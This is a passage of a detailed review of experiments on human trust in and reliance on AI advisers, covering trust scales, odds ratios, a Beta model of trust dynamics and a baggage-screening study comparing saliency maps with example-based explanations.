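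Later tests support scoring trust and distrust separately. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) found that answers to Jian and colleagues' scale did not fit a single factor, meaning one underlying attitude, and fitted much better with trust and distrust as separate factors. In a later version of that work, von Felten, Aeschbach and colleagues describe a preregistered experiment in which 1,485 people watched interactions with AI systems. Reviewers for George Mason University's scale database note that Jian and colleagues tested words, but that it is unclear whether they ever tested the finished statements. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. A constant skew would affect measurements of changes in trust less than measurements of its absolute level.

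Scores on the questionnaire do depend on how well a system works. In one of the studies in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 270 people read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed well or badly. Trust scores were much higher for the better version of each system, and they predicted whether people said they would follow its recommendations. But the systems were imaginary, and people stated their intentions just after filling in the questionnaire.

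A twelve-item trust questionnaire interrupts a series of decisions and may influence them, so researchers usually give it only at the end of a block. They may then have 30 records of reliance for each trust score and cannot tell which decision changed the person's attitude. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-item version for more frequent use. It also cites a 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues, which found 30 different trust scales and reported that researchers most often wrote their own questions, in many cases only one. Trust scores from different experiments are therefore often not comparable.

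### When reported trust and behaviour diverge

Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, tested whether people who say they trust an AI will let it decide for them. Their 360 participants classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous from a list of features. In five training cases, they saw a feature-based explanation, the AI's estimated probabilities and feedback. They then got 20 new cases without explanations. For each one, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to the AI without seeing its prediction.

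Participants delegated only 35% of decisions to the AI, although delegating more would have raised their expected score. The AI was wrong in about 20% of cases, while people who decided for themselves were wrong 44.8% of the time. A right answer earned 15 points and a wrong one lost either 10 or 25, depending on the group. At those error rates, under the heavier penalty, a delegated decision earned about 7 points on average, while a person's own decision lost about 3.

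Participants mostly declined to use the AI, yet their reported trust in it rose after the test, and most said they tended to trust it. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues think the AI's low error rate improved people's opinion of it. People who delegated more decisions reported slightly more trust, but the number of delegated decisions accounted for only about 1% of the remaining differences in trust scores.

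Delegation is a demanding test of trust because people cannot inspect the answer before they accept it. They may also have kept decisions because they wanted to try the task themselves. But reported trust and behaviour can also differ with ordinary advice. In the hotel-review experiment, relative AI reliance rose with explanations, while average trust on a seven-point scale was almost the same with explanations (4.40) as without them (4.45). Trust still had some connection with behaviour, since people who reported more of it were more likely both to accept good advice and to give up right answers for bad advice.

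### Verification as a measure

People can also check what an AI tells them, and their final answers won't show whether they did. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, measured this directly in a fact-checking experiment. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and stated certainty. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. Participants could open two evidence documents for each claim before choosing whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

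The explanations made no significant difference to how often participants used the AI's verdict or how much they trusted the AI. Participants used 73% of its right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. But the explanations reduced checking, which would not have shown up if the experiment had measured only trust and agreement. Participants without explanations opened all the evidence documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

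The reduction in checking is harder to interpret because the explanations summarised the evidence. People may have sensibly skipped reading they didn't need, or they may have accepted a summary they should have checked. They may also have opened documents without reading them. Warren and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more followed it more often and said they used the evidence less, which suggests that some checking reflects distrust.

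How much people check also depends on how much effort checking takes. In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, while Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. They suggest that participants checked more because the evidence was on the same screen. Checking rates are therefore easiest to compare within one experiment, where the effort stays the same. In baggage screening, researchers can measure checking by counting requests to open a bag or see an explanation.

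### How to read an odds ratio

Experiments with repeated decisions often report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people overrode an AI's wrong advice 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The odds of overriding it were 0.400/0.600 = 0.67 without explanations and 0.377/0.623 = 0.61 with them. The odds ratio is 0.61/0.67 = 0.91, so the odds of overriding wrong advice were 9% lower with explanations.

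An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 1.20. The data therefore fit a moderate fall in overriding, no change or a small rise, and don't prove that explanations are harmless. From a starting rate of 40%, the interval's limits correspond to overriding rates of about 32% and 44%.

Odds ratios are easy to mistake for ratios of percentages. An odds ratio of 2 raises a 10% probability to 18%, a 50% probability to 67% and a 90% probability to 95%.

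Repeated decisions add a complication, because 30 decisions by one screener are not 30 independent pieces of evidence. Some people accept almost everything, and some bags are hard for everyone. A mixed logistic model allows for this. If p is the probability that person i accepts the AI's answer on item j, a simple version is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bE + uᵢ + vⱼ.

Here E is 1 when the person sees an explanation and 0 otherwise, and a is the baseline. The term uᵢ is the person's tendency to accept answers, and vⱼ is the item's tendency to have its answer accepted. The model is called "mixed" because it combines effects that are the same for everyone with effects that vary between people and items. The odds ratio for explanations is eᵇ. It compares the odds of acceptance with and without an explanation for the same person and item, so it may differ from a ratio calculated from overall percentages.

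A statistical model can test whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong only if it includes an interaction term, which lets the effect of explanations differ between the two. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so people may have accepted more of both.

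Interactions can also look larger in percentage points than in odds. In the bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the percentage-point gap between acceptance of right and wrong labels was more than twice as large with mixed examples as with same-species ones. But the odds of accepting a right label were 2.9 times those of accepting a wrong one with same-species examples and 3.8 times with mixed ones, a smaller increase.

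### Telling error detection from distrust

Suppose the software labels an umbrella handle "knife" and the screener, who can see that it is a handle, clears the bag. Agreement with the software falls, but this shows only that the screener caught an error. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, a person can trust an adviser in general and still reject a particular piece of advice as wrong. Lost trust would appear as lower agreement on later answers, after the errors have stopped, or on answers the screener cannot check.

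Two invented screeners illustrate the difference:

| Share of AI answers accepted | Right answers before the errors | Visibly wrong answers | Right answers after the errors | Later answers the screener cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener who detects errors but keeps trusting the AI | 90% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Screener who also loses trust | 90% | 40% | 65% | 65% |

Successful error detection and a collapse of trust look identical while the AI is making errors. If an experiment stopped at that point, the same drop in agreement could be reported as either one. Accepting a wrong answer is equally ambiguous, since the screener may have forgiven the AI or never noticed the mistake.

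Later answers are better evidence of trust in the AI, but agreement with it can fall for reasons other than lost trust. People may grow more confident in their own judgement with practice, or they may get tired. A comparison group whose AI never makes errors can help rule out these explanations, because practice and tiredness should affect both groups. Researchers can also use items that people cannot judge for themselves, such as unfamiliar objects. People then have little visible evidence to go on, so whether they accept the AI's answer depends more on what they think of the AI.

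Whether participants get feedback also affects the comparison. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues told participants after every test decision whether their answer was right, while Schemmer and colleagues gave no feedback during the main task. Without feedback, an explanation that makes errors easier to see may reduce trust more than one that hides them. A trust questionnaire at the end would then make the more useful explanation look worse.

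People can also lose accuracy by agreeing less often with AI answers they cannot check. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which they cannot. When people cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, they are most accurate if they always follow an AI that is better than they are on average and never follow one that is worse. A screener who is right 70% of the time would therefore lose accuracy by rejecting uncheckable answers from an AI that is still right 80% of the time, however many errors the AI had made earlier.

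## How trust forms and changes from one decision to the next

An AI error may damage trust more if it comes before the user has seen the AI do well. To test this, researchers show people the AI's right and wrong answers in different orders, so that only the timing of the errors differs.

### Early and late errors

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each with a name from a simulated AI and a saliency map. An entomologist on the team made the maps by marking the parts she would use to identify the animal. The AI was right about 19 pictures and wrong about 21. Some participants saw all the right answers first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures. Of the 111 people in the analysis, about half had at least a year of university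 courses in entomology.

The order in which people saw the AI's errors and its right answers mattered a great deal to the experts but made no significant difference to the novices, who overestimated the AI's accuracy either way. Experts who saw the errors first reported lower average trust than any other group, and their trust rose only slightly once the AI began to get everything right. Of these 27 experts, 8 said afterwards that their trust had increased a little, 5 said it had fallen and 11 said they had not trusted the AI at all. One noticed the improvement but still distrusted the AI because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous". Among the 28 experts who saw the right answers first, 21 said their trust had started high and then fallen.

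Averaging trust ratings, however, can exaggerate how much first impressions matter. An error in the first five pictures can lower all eight ratings, while an error in the last five can lower only the last. Early errors would therefore reduce the average more even if people gave them no special weight.

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) spread the errors over several days in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*. The 201 participants completed three sessions, held two days apart, with two searches in each. In each search, they looked on a housing website for the one home out of 12 that met a list of requirements. They could ask an AI for a suggestion, then submit it or check its details first. The AI's suggestions were either both right or both wrong within a session, and eight groups covered every order of right and wrong sessions. Participants filled in Jian and colleagues' trust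 questionnaire after each session.

Among the groups with only one good session, average trust was higher when that session came first than when it came last. With two good sessions, the position of the bad one made no significant difference. In the group that started with the bad session, trust rose after the second session and again after the third, although Tolmeijer and colleagues had predicted that it would not recover.

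Participants' behaviour depended heavily on the current suggestion. Those who opened a suggestion submitted it 62% of the time in good sessions and 15% of the time in bad ones. Even after two bad sessions, about 70% of those who opened a correct suggestion in the third session submitted it. They could check a home against the requirements, so they did not have to judge the AI by its past performance.

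The groups had only 24 to 26 people each, so small differences between them are hard to interpret. In the first search, before anyone had seen any advice, the share who asked for it already ranged from 54% to 85% across the groups.

In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (2024), Kahr, Rooks and colleagues found that trust could also recover quickly after occasional errors. The three experiments therefore conflict on how long the damage from early errors lasts, since Nourani and colleagues found little recovery and the other two teams found a good deal. One likely reason is the number of errors. The entomologists saw 21 wrong answers followed by 19 right ones, while the house hunters who started badly saw two wrong suggestions followed by four right ones. By the end, the entomologists' AI had still been wrong more often than right, so their low trust was reasonable.

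### Early exposure to an AI's weaknesses

A training exercise can also give people a poor first impression. *To Err Is AI!* (Bharos, 2022) tested whether debugging an AI would teach people when to rely on it. The 234 participants judged whether reviews were deceptive, with advice from an AI. In the debugging exercise, they corrected the highlighting that showed how words had influenced the AI, then got feedback on their corrections. During the rest of the experiment, they got no feedback on the AI's performance.

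The exercise did not make reliance more appropriate. Participants relied on the AI less afterwards, and Bharos suggests this may be because they saw its weaknesses early. They also got no feedback on the other reviews, so they had no series of confirmed successes to weigh against the faults they had seen.

Low reliance can sustain itself. *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice* reports that people underused an algorithm's advice, particularly after early errors, and that rejecting advice made them more likely to reject it again. In the housing experiment, people who stopped asking for suggestions could not find out whether the suggestions had improved. In the group whose three sessions were all bad, the share who asked for suggestions fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last.

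### Example-based explanations and feedback

AI errors on real tasks rarely occur in one block. In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) scattered errors through a leaf-identification task and tracked trust during each decision. The 33 participants, all staff at a US national laboratory, made 27 decisions in each of eight conditions, and the AI was right in 20 of them per condition. For each leaf, they chose whether to follow the AI and then learned whether it had been right. They could adjust an on-screen trust meter, from −100 to +100, at any time.

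Six of the conditions had example-based explanations and two had none. The software chose training examples from the predicted species and from others that the AI might have confused with it. These examples could show that a label was doubtful, like the mixed examples in the bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. They were photographs of leaves in some conditions and charts of the 14 features the AI used in others.

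Both kinds of example improved appropriate reliance, but photographs helped much more than charts. With photographs, people made good decisions almost every time. When a recommendation was wrong, they also tended to lower the trust meter before they saw feedback, which suggests they had spotted the error themselves. People shown charts did not adjust the meter before feedback.

Feedback then strongly changed the meter's direction, whether or not people had an explanation. Yang and colleagues report that the effect of feedback was 0.73 standard deviations (Cohen's d). After feedback, the effect of having an explanation was 0.34 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.65, so it may have been zero.

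This analysis counted only whether the meter went up or down, so it does not show how far trust fell after an error or how long it took to recover. Participants also expected some errors, because the instructions said the AI was right about 70–90% of the time.

### A formal model of trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe how trust might change after each success or failure. Their model predicts a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

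trust = α/(α + β).

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a different fixed weight to β. *TIP* (2023), a later model for teams of people and robots, treats α and β as a person's positive and negative experiences so far. Their starting values represent the person's experience before encountering this system. The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a spread of possible values between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its average.

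Guo and Yang chose this form to match three earlier findings: current trust depends on previous trust, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes with experience. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a screener starts with α = β = 2, and a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 3.

| Stage | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
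| After 12 successes | 14 | 2 | 0.875 |
| After 3 failures | 14 | 11 | 0.56 |
| After 24 more successes | 38 | 11 | 0.78 |

Three failures undo most of the trust the screener gained from 12 successes, and 24 more successes do not fully restore it. It would take 63 successes in a row after the failures for trust to return to 0.875. Recovery can be faster in practice, as in the baggage-screening experiment, where agreement with the AI recovered fully.

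Trust also settles below the AI's accuracy when failures count more than successes. If the AI is right 90% of the time and each failure counts three times as much as a success, the screener's trust approaches 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75.

A success can change trust more than a failure does, even when failures have three times the weight. If the three failures come first, trust drops to 0.15. Another failure would then lower it by 0.03, but a success would raise it by 0.06, because trust has more room to rise than to fall. When trust is high, it has more room to fall, so a failure would have the larger effect even with equal weights. A sharp fall after an error therefore does not prove that people give errors extra weight.

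Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in a simulated surveillance task. Participants steered four drones and checked the drones' images for threats, helped by an automatic detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang estimated the model's two starting values and two weights separately for each person, using the other 38 people's data as a guide. The model's predictions were typically off by 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, a smaller error than that of two earlier models. For most people, the detector's failures had more weight than its successes.

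The model treats misses and false alarms as the same kind of failure. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars in which missed obstacles affected trust more than false alarms did. A version for baggage screening might therefore need separate weights for the two errors.

### Does the model explain first impressions?

In the model, final trust depends only on how many successes and failures the person has seen, although their order affects trust along the way. If the screener's three failures come before all 36 successes, trust still ends at 0.78.

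This model reproduces much of what happened with the entomologists. With the illustrative weights, 21 errors would reduce trust to 0.03, and the 19 right answers that followed would raise it only to 0.24. Among experts who saw the right answers first, trust would climb to 0.91, then fall to the same 0.24. The model therefore predicts low trust with a slight rise in one group and a steep fall in the other, as Nourani and colleagues found, without giving first impressions any special role. First impressions may still have one, as some of the experts' comments suggest.

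The model fits the housing experiment less well. If each session counts as two successes or two failures, the model predicts an average trust of 0.41 when the only good session comes first and 0.18 when it comes last. Tolmeijer and colleagues found a difference in that direction. But the model also predicts an average of 0.62 when the only bad session comes last and 0.32 when it comes first, and they found no significant difference between those groups, although the predicted gap is larger. People may give recent experience more weight than the model does, or they may be more forgiving of a system that seems to be improving, as Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest.

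### Where an explanation could enter the model

Guo and Yang assume that people can see whether each task succeeded, and their model has no term for explanations. An explanation could plausibly enter the model in two places, but this is an interpretation that Guo and Yang did not test.

An explanation could change how likely the user is to notice an error. Suppose the screener in the table notices only one of the three failures and mistakes the other two for successes. Then α rises to 16 and β to 5, and trust is 0.76 instead of 0.56.

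An explanation could also change how much weight the user gives an error. If a saliency map shows that the software mistook an umbrella handle for a blade, the screener may find the mistake understandable and lose less trust in the software. If the weight of a failure falls from 3 to 1, trust after three failures is 0.74. Apologies and other repair messages might also work by reducing this weight.

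The two screeners would report almost the same trust, but one has missed two errors and the other has caught all three.

Whether people noticed the AI's errors seems to explain some of the results above. The novices' trust did not depend on when the errors about insects came, and Nourani and colleagues think this was because the novices could not identify those errors. Photographs of leaves helped people spot errors before they received feedback. Once feedback had revealed every error, explanations could no longer affect whether people noticed the errors, and the explanations had little clear effect on the trust meter.

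Explanations can also lower trust when the AI's prediction is correct. Bharos cites earlier research in which this happened when people disagreed with the AI's reasons.

### Confident errors

In the model, trust recovers steadily when correct answers resume, but people's trust does not always do this. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. A simulated AI answered 60 questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not look up the answers. They judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then saw the result.

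The AI was normally right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence was 45–85% when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong, so confidence was a useful guide to whether an answer was right. In one group, however, the AI got questions 11 to 15 wrong with a stated confidence of 70–100%, then returned to normal for the last 45 questions.

Those five errors had lasting effects. Participants who saw them bet an average of 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in a control group that did not. They correctly judged the AI's answers 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the control group. After the errors, they earned about 4.0 cents per question, while the control group earned 5.2. Another group saw five right answers for which the AI stated a confidence of only 10–40%. Their bets fell less, but their earnings still fell to 4.2 cents per question.

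Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Later earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 2.9¢ |

A single error had no significant effect on bets. Three errors did, but bets stopped falling after five errors. In the Beta model, by contrast, every further failure lowers trust. The model also predicts more recovery than people showed. If an answer counts as a success when the AI's confidence suited it, the illustrative weights give a trust of 0.41 right after five errors and 0.77 at the end of the game. But participants who saw five errors bet almost the same amount after question 40 as before it. Using a single weight for all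 failures may be too simple if a confident error lowers trust more than a hesitant one, or if a run of errors persuades people that the system has changed.

Bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI. Participants bet on their own judgement of its answer, so someone who distrusted it could still bet heavily that it was wrong. Smaller bets may partly reflect doubt about how to read the AI's confidence. The damage lasted for 45 questions, but the game took less than seven minutes on average, so the results don't show whether it would last until the next day.

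Distrust also spread from one type of question to the other. In another version of the game, the AI made confident errors only on mathematics questions or only on trivia questions. Bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the affected type and 0.5 cents on the other. The Beta model has a single trust value for the whole system, so it cannot represent this partial spread.

Some data support the model's basic assumption that trust carries over from one decision to the next. When Dhuliawala and colleagues predicted people's bets from the AI's stated confidence alone, they were off by 2.9 cents on average. Adding each person's history reduced the error to 2.0 cents, and the person's average previous bet was the most useful information.

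### People whose reports barely change

Many people report no change in how likely they think an AI is to be right after most of its successes and failures. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each person completed ten trials per task, 7,200 in total. On each trial, they decided whether to use the AI, learned whether it was right and then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future.

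The estimate did not change in 67.3% of trials, and in 76.4% it either stayed the same or changed by less than five points. People were more likely to change it when the result was more surprising, and they changed it somewhat more often in the first three trials of a task than later.

Biswas and colleagues compared the reports with a benchmark of rational learning, the Beta model with a weight of 1 for both successes and failures. On average, estimates moved about half as far as the benchmark predicted (a slope of 0.494), largely because many reports did not change at all. The smaller number that did change moved nearly as far as predicted (a slope of 0.949). Biswas and colleagues warn that this higher figure describes only the reports that changed and does not measure how well people learn.

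A person may also learn something without changing the estimate they report. Someone who thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, and whose past experience counts for as much as ten trials, should raise that estimate to only 72.7% after a success and lower it to 63.6% after a failure. Many people may not bother to move a slider by less than three points, and others may round their answers or get tired of giving them.

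Even so, people who never changed their reports ended up with worse estimates of the AI's accuracy, although they had seen results just as surprising as everyone else had. By the end of a task, their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else.

Biswas and colleagues also compared 13 models of how each person's estimates might change over a task. A model in which estimates stayed the same fitted best in 35.5% of cases. One with different learning rates for good and bad news came second, at 26.1%, and the benchmark with equal weights fitted best in only 0.9%. This gives some support to Guo and Yang's use of separate weights. But ten trials are too few to identify how a person learns with much certainty. When Biswas and colleagues simulated people who learned at different rates from good and bad news, they identified the right model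 only 40% of the time.

Average trust may therefore dip slightly after an error because a few people's reports fall sharply while most show no change. If an explanation makes the dip smaller, fewer people may have reacted to the error, or the same number may have reacted less strongly.

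## A baggage-screening experiment that followed users before, during and after AI errors

Wang and colleagues tracked how people used an AI before, during and after a run of errors. The AI's answers came with a saliency map, similar examples or no explanation. During the errors, the saliency-map groups agreed with the AI less often than the similar-examples groups. Agreement recovered once the AI was right again, and most ratings of the AI were better at the end than at the start. About two thirds of the people in the map and example groups had no picture to inspect when the AI was wrong, which makes the comparison between the two explanations less direct.

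### The task

The experiment ran online with US residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Wang and colleagues registered their plan in advance and analysed data from 280 people. Participants earned $8, plus 15 cents for each bag they judged correctly, and took about 29 minutes on average.

The X-rays came from SIXray, a public collection of more than a million baggage images. Participants looked for familiar objects such as guns, knives, wrenches, pliers and scissors. They were told in a tutorial that the AI was right 84.7% of the time. They then passed a quiz, practised on two bags and filled in Jian and colleagues' 12-item trust questionnaire.

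The main task had 39 bags. The AI was right about the first 12, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. Of the 36 bags it judged correctly, 24 contained a prohibited object. Half of the 36 were hard, because objects overlapped or lay at odd angles.

Wang and colleagues created the three errors by choosing easy bags and changing the AI's answers to wrong ones, so that participants could notice the errors without help. In a pilot study, people working without AI judged 91.3% of bags correctly. In the same pilot, three errors in a row lowered agreement more than a single error did, but agreement returned to its earlier level in both cases.

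For each bag, participants saw the X-ray and the AI's answer and stated whether they agreed. They then decided whether to open the bag. Opening it showed which prohibited objects were inside, but delayed the next bag by 10 seconds. Participants who left the bag closed submitted the AI's answer if they had agreed with it, or their own if they had not. Opening bags was the only way to get feedback before the end of the study.

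A clock counted down from 30 minutes, and participants did not know how many bags there were. Opening all 39 would have taken six and a half minutes.

Participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so the results cannot show which decisions the AI changed. Accuracy also reflects both judgement and checking, because a participant could agree with a wrong answer from the AI, open the bag anyway and still submit the right one.

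### The 14 conditions

Participants saw saliency maps, similar examples or no explanations. Those who had explanations saw them with every bag, only when they asked, or only with bags that were hard to screen. Wang and colleagues added the last condition because people in the pilot had asked for explanations more often for these bags. The AI's three errors were all false alarms for some participants and all misses for others.

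These choices made 12 conditions with explanations. Two more conditions, one for each type of error, had no explanations. Each of the 14 conditions had about 20 people.

Wang and colleagues compared explanations with no explanations among the 121 people who saw an explanation with every bag or never saw one. They compared maps with examples among 232 people from the 12 explanation conditions.

### Agreement before, during and after the errors

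Agreement with the AI fell sharply during the errors and recovered afterwards. Among the 121 people, the odds of agreeing were 73 times as high before the errors as during them, and 87 times as high afterwards. For example, if people agreed with 95% of the AI's answers at the start, these ratios would mean they agreed with about 21% during the errors and 96% afterwards.

In this group, people agreed with the AI more often with similar examples than with saliency maps or no explanation. The odds of agreement were 0.59 times as high with no explanation as with similar examples (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.85), and 0.68 times as high with saliency maps as with similar examples (0.47 to 0.99). Agreement did not differ significantly between saliency maps and no explanation. If people with similar examples agreed with 90% of the AI's answers, these ratios would give about 86% agreement with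 saliency maps and 84% with no explanation.

In the group of 232, people shown maps and people shown examples agreed with the AI at similar rates before and after the errors. During the errors, agreement fell further among people shown maps (odds ratio 0.300, 0.163 to 0.555). If people shown examples agreed with 20% of the wrong answers, that ratio would mean people shown maps agreed with about 7%.

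Accuracy showed the same pattern. While the AI was making errors, the odds of a correct final answer with examples were 0.255 times the odds with maps (0.112 to 0.578). If people with maps got 95% of these bags right, people with examples would get about 83% right. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation before or after the errors.

Wang and colleagues suggest that maps showed participants where the AI's attention was misplaced, while examples may have given them false confidence in the label by showing two real knives beside a false alarm. Other studies have found that examples help people catch errors. Wang and colleagues think this is because those studies used examples from several classes, while theirs used only the class the AI had named. They also note that baggage screening depends on finding an object in a cluttered image, which may favour maps.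 Examples may be more useful for identifying unfamiliar things such as mushrooms or leaves.

### Did maps help, or did examples mislead?

The gap could exist because maps helped people reject errors, because examples led people to accept them, or both. Telling these possibilities apart requires a comparison with people who received no explanation.

In that comparison, the effect of explanation type did not differ significantly between the three phases (p = 0.203). The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that people with maps were better at rejecting errors than people with no explanation. Across all 39 bags, people agreed with the AI about as often with maps as with no explanation, and more often with examples, so it is more likely that examples raised agreement than that maps lowered it.

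But the test could easily have missed a real benefit from maps, because it had only about 40 people for each type of explanation and each person saw only three errors.

The results for these 121 people would also fit a simpler account, in which examples made every answer somewhat more persuasive. An odds ratio of 0.59 for no explanation means that examples multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.7. That would raise agreement with right answers from 95% to only 97%, but agreement with wrong answers from 15% to 23%. The same persuasive effect would therefore be hard to notice until the AI made errors, when it would do visible harm.

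The larger group's results count against this account, because the gap between maps and examples appeared only while the AI was making errors, but that group has its own problem.

### Most participants had no picture beside the errors

Because a clear result came with only a sentence, people in the miss conditions had no picture to inspect during the errors.

Participants who got explanations only with hard bags had nothing to inspect either, because all three errors were on easy bags.

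| When explanations appeared | Beside a false alarm | Beside a miss |
|---|---|---|
| With every bag | Map or examples | Sentence |
| On request | Map or examples, if requested | Sentence, if requested |
| With hard bags only | Nothing | Nothing |

A map or a pair of examples could therefore appear beside a wrong answer in only four of the 12 explanation conditions, and in two of those, participants had to ask for it. The odds ratio of 0.300, however, is based on all 12 conditions.

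If maps work by showing that the AI looked in the wrong place, their advantage should be largest where people could see a map beside a false alarm. Wang and colleagues did not test this. Their analysis let the effects of explanation type and error type each vary between phases, but it did not include a three-way interaction, which would let the difference between maps and examples in each phase depend on the type of error. With about 20 people per condition and three errors each, the test would have been weak anyway.

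Earlier bags may also have influenced people who had no picture during the errors. Those who had seen maps for several bags may have formed a habit of searching the X-ray, and those who had seen pairs of real knives may have come to trust the AI's labels. This would be a real effect of explanation type, but not the one Wang and colleagues propose.

The experimenters planted the false alarms, so the explanations shown with them may not resemble those a detector would produce when it actually mistakes one object for another.

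Wang and colleagues also excluded one person who agreed with all three wrong answers, which they took to show a severe lack of understanding or attention. They may be right, but accepting every error is also the most extreme form of the over-reliance they wanted to study. One person makes little difference among 281, but in a condition of about 20 people, including that person's three answers could raise agreement with wrong answers by almost five percentage points.

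### False alarms and misses

Participants agreed with false alarms and misses at similar rates, but during the errors, the odds of opening a bag to check it were 3.4 times higher for false alarms than for misses (2.3 to 5.1). Explanation type did not significantly affect how often participants opened bags.

Requests for explanations differed even more. Among 71 people who got explanations on request, the odds of asking for one during the errors were 30 times higher for false alarms than for misses (12 to 78). Both differences disappeared when the AI was right again.

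Wang and colleagues give several possible reasons. An alarm calls for action, and people may open the bag because they dislike the uncertainty of an alarm they cannot explain. When the AI misses something, people may trust their own eyes and attribute the error to an oversight. By then, they may also have learned that the explanation for a clear bag was only a sentence that told them little new.

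Some of the difference may reflect how often the AI raised an alarm rather than its errors. During the error phase, all three answers were alarms in the false-alarm conditions, and all three called the bag clear in the miss conditions. About two thirds of the AI's correct answers were alarms. If people requested an explanation for 60% of alarms and 10% of clear results, whether or not the AI was right, they would request one for about 43% of bags in the first phase. During the error phase, the rate would rise to 60% in the false-alarm conditions and fall to 10% in the miss conditions, an odds ratio of 13.5, even if nobody had noticed an error. Comparing false alarms with correct alarms, and misses with correct clear results, would remove this problem.

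After the errors, people who had seen misses agreed with the AI slightly more than people who had seen false alarms (odds ratio 1.21, 1.00 to 1.46), roughly the difference between 96% and 95% agreement. Wang and colleagues think the more concrete explanations shown with false alarms may have made people less willing to agree later. But false alarms also give people a reason to doubt later alarms, which made up about two thirds of the AI's correct answers, while misses give them a reason to doubt only the clear results.

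People who saw false alarms also judged the AI more harshly in the final questionnaire. The odds of a higher integrity rating were 4.5 times as high after misses as after false alarms (1.5 to 13.6), and the odds of a higher harmfulness rating were 0.43 times as high (0.19 to 0.97). This is surprising, because missing a weapon is usually more dangerous than stopping a harmless bag. Wang and colleagues suggest that visual explanations made the AI's mistakes more obvious. Another possibility is that people in the false-alarm conditions more often knew for certain that the AI was wrong, because they had opened more of the bags.

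### Reported trust after the last bag

By the end, people rated the AI higher on the questionnaire's favourable statements and lower on the unfavourable ones, except that ratings for "The AI behaves in an underhanded manner" did not change significantly.

Participants filled in the questionnaire only before the first bag and after the last one, so their answers do not show whether trust fell and then recovered. They also had good reason to think better of the AI by the end. At first, they knew it only from the tutorial and two practice bags. It then got 36 of 39 bags right, or 92%, compared with the 84.7% they had been told to expect, and its last 24 answers were all correct.

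No group used an error-free AI, so the experiment cannot show how much higher trust would have been without the errors, or whether agreement would have risen over the session through practice.

Participants' renewed agreement with the AI is also limited evidence of trust, because they could judge most bags by eye. Their agreement on the hard bags alone would be better evidence.

Explanation type had little effect on reported trust. Among the 121 people who always or never saw explanations, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly for any statement. In the larger group, people who had used maps felt more familiar with the AI afterwards than people who had used examples (odds ratio 2.9, 1.3 to 6.6). Wang and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that feature-based explanations give people a stronger sense of understanding an AI.

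### Explanations on request

The way participants received explanations had a clearer effect on reported trust. Those who could ask for an explanation reported more trust in the AI than those who saw one with every bag.

| Rating | Comparison | Odds ratio for a higher rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI | On request vs every bag | 2.87 | 1.12–7.36 |
| Trust in the AI | On request vs every bag | 3.04 | 1.25–7.41 |
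| AI is dependable | On request vs every bag | 3.79 | 1.61–8.95 |
| AI is dependable | Hard bags only vs every bag | 2.70 | 1.19–6.13 |
| AI is harmful | On request vs hard bags only | 0.24 | 0.09–0.65 |

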